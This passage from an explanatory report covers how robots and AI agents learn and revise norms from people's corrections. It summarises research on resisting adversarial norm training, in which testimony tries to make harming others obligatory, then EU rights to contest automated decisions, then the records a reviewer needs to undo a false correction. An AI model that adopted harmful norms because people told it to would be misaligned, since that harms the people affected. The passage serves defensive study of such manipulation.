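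In simulations with 20 blocks and three possible owners, the robot's learned norms predicted 99.5 percent of permissions correctly when it knew every owner and heard a verdict on every block. With uncertain ownership and verdicts on only a quarter of the blocks, they predicted 76 percent correctly, compared with 58 percent for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. In a task where it had to throw away everything it was allowed to, the robot made about six mistakes, while one that learned nothing would have made 15. All the corrections in these tests were true, so the tests don't show how the robot handles a false claim.

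### Norms that no testimony can remove

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested a version of the irremovable norm. Their agent learns norms from what people tell it but starts with five axioms. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and restricting their access to resources, and the fifth is a duty to help. If the agent can derive a verdict from an axiom, that verdict stands however many people contradict it. For example, because kicking a dog harms it, the agent judges kicking dogs impermissible even if everyone recommends it.

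For the test, the researchers took descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and made that behaviour obligatory. In this "Inverted World", people must hit others and eat with their fingers. The agent should reject the norm of hitting but accept the norm of eating with fingers, which is only a convention.

| Items | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
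| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Local conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms protected the prohibitions because a ban on harm covers every way of harming, including kicking. They did not protect the obligations, since a duty to help can be met in other ways than sharing, so the agent can't derive a duty to share from it. The one convention the agent failed to learn was talking back to a teacher, which its background knowledge connected with harm.

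The test somewhat favours the axioms. When the original studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their principles, and they added missing concepts to the agent's knowledge by hand. The items were also simpler than a case like surgery, where a surgeon must cut a patient to cure her and the same act is both a duty and a harm. Olson and Forbus consider this contradiction useful because it exposes a real dilemma, but the agent still has to decide what to do.

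In the shop, such axioms would let a user teach the robot that customers pay at the end of the month, because paying late by agreement takes nothing from anyone, but not that theft is fine. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on whether the robot can recognize which acts count as taking something, and on the designers who chose the axioms. The axioms also need exceptions for consent. A patient who agrees to surgery is using her authority over her own body, and an unconditional ban on harm would override her decision.

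### What the law lets people contest

European law gives people some rights against automated decisions. Suppose a recruiting agent has learned from past hiring that it must reject anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. A woman who spent two years caring for her mother applies, and the agent rejects her.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the company relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, Article 22(3) entitles her to have a human intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision. If a recruiter genuinely made the decision and the agent only advised, Article 22 doesn't apply.

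The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system. The employer appoints these overseers, and the applicant has no such power. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a different decision.

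None of these provisions gives her a right to change the norm, and the employer can satisfy each of them case by case. If she succeeds, the recruiter may invite her to an interview, but the agent will still reject the next carer. The explanation may reveal the norm, and she could then challenge it on other grounds, for instance as indirect discrimination if women take more career breaks than men.

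| Provision | Who can use it | What it allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The applicant | Human intervention and a challenge to the decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | Overriding or reversing an output | December 2027 for recruitment |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | An explanation of the decision | August 2026, but see below |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems that were due to apply from August 2026, the National Law Review reported in July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, which may include some robots. The Omnibus did not change the date of the GDPR right.

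The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter of the Act, which the European Commission's original Omnibus proposal did not postpone. If the final text didn't postpone it either, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal postponed the provisions that define them, so applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

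### What a later reviewer needs

Any of these people can be wrong or claim an authority they lack, so a later reviewer, such as a court, an operator or the shop, needs enough information to reverse a correction. For example, the user might tell the robot that she pays the shop monthly, and the shop might later complain that it never agreed to that.

| What the record should contain | Example | What goes wrong without it |
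|---|---|---|
| The old norm, with its priority, weight and source | Rule 1, priority 1, learned from watching shoppers | The reviewer restores it at the wrong priority |
| The disputed trip, including the value of each proposition | Watch unpaid, money for one item | A mistake of fact looks like a faulty norm |
| The user's words and the formula the robot made from them | "I pay at the end of the month" | Nobody can tell a false statement from a bad translation |
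| Her role, and how the robot checked it | Claimed to have an account; no check | A bare claim looks like proven authority |
| The others affected, and what they said | The shop; not asked | The reviewer assumes that the shop agreed |
| The reach and starting date of the change | Her purchases, this shop, from January | The reversal covers too much or too little |
| What later depended on it | Nine unpaid purchases, a copy on another robot | The norm is restored but the debts and the copy remain |

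The robot should keep every correction in order, so that it can undo a disputed one by taking it out and applying the others again. Restoring a January copy of the rules would also delete later corrections, such as an exception for presents that the user added in February. Some later corrections may no longer make sense once the disputed one is removed. If the user told the robot in March to buy no more than 50 euros' worth on account, that limit has no purpose once the account is gone. The robot should flag such cases for the reviewer and not decide them itself.

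A thorough record also creates a privacy problem. Someone who explains why a rule should not apply to her may mention her health, her debts or her family. The reviewer needs to know that she gave a reason and whether anyone checked it, but often doesn't need the details. The robot could store a short description of the reason and keep her exact words only while someone can still appeal.

The shop can complain only if it knows about the change. In this example, it found out from its unpaid bills, but a hospital patient may never learn that a robot discussed their records with the wrong visitor. When a correction affects someone who was not part of the conversation, the robot should tell that person what changed and how to object, preferably before it acts on the new rule.
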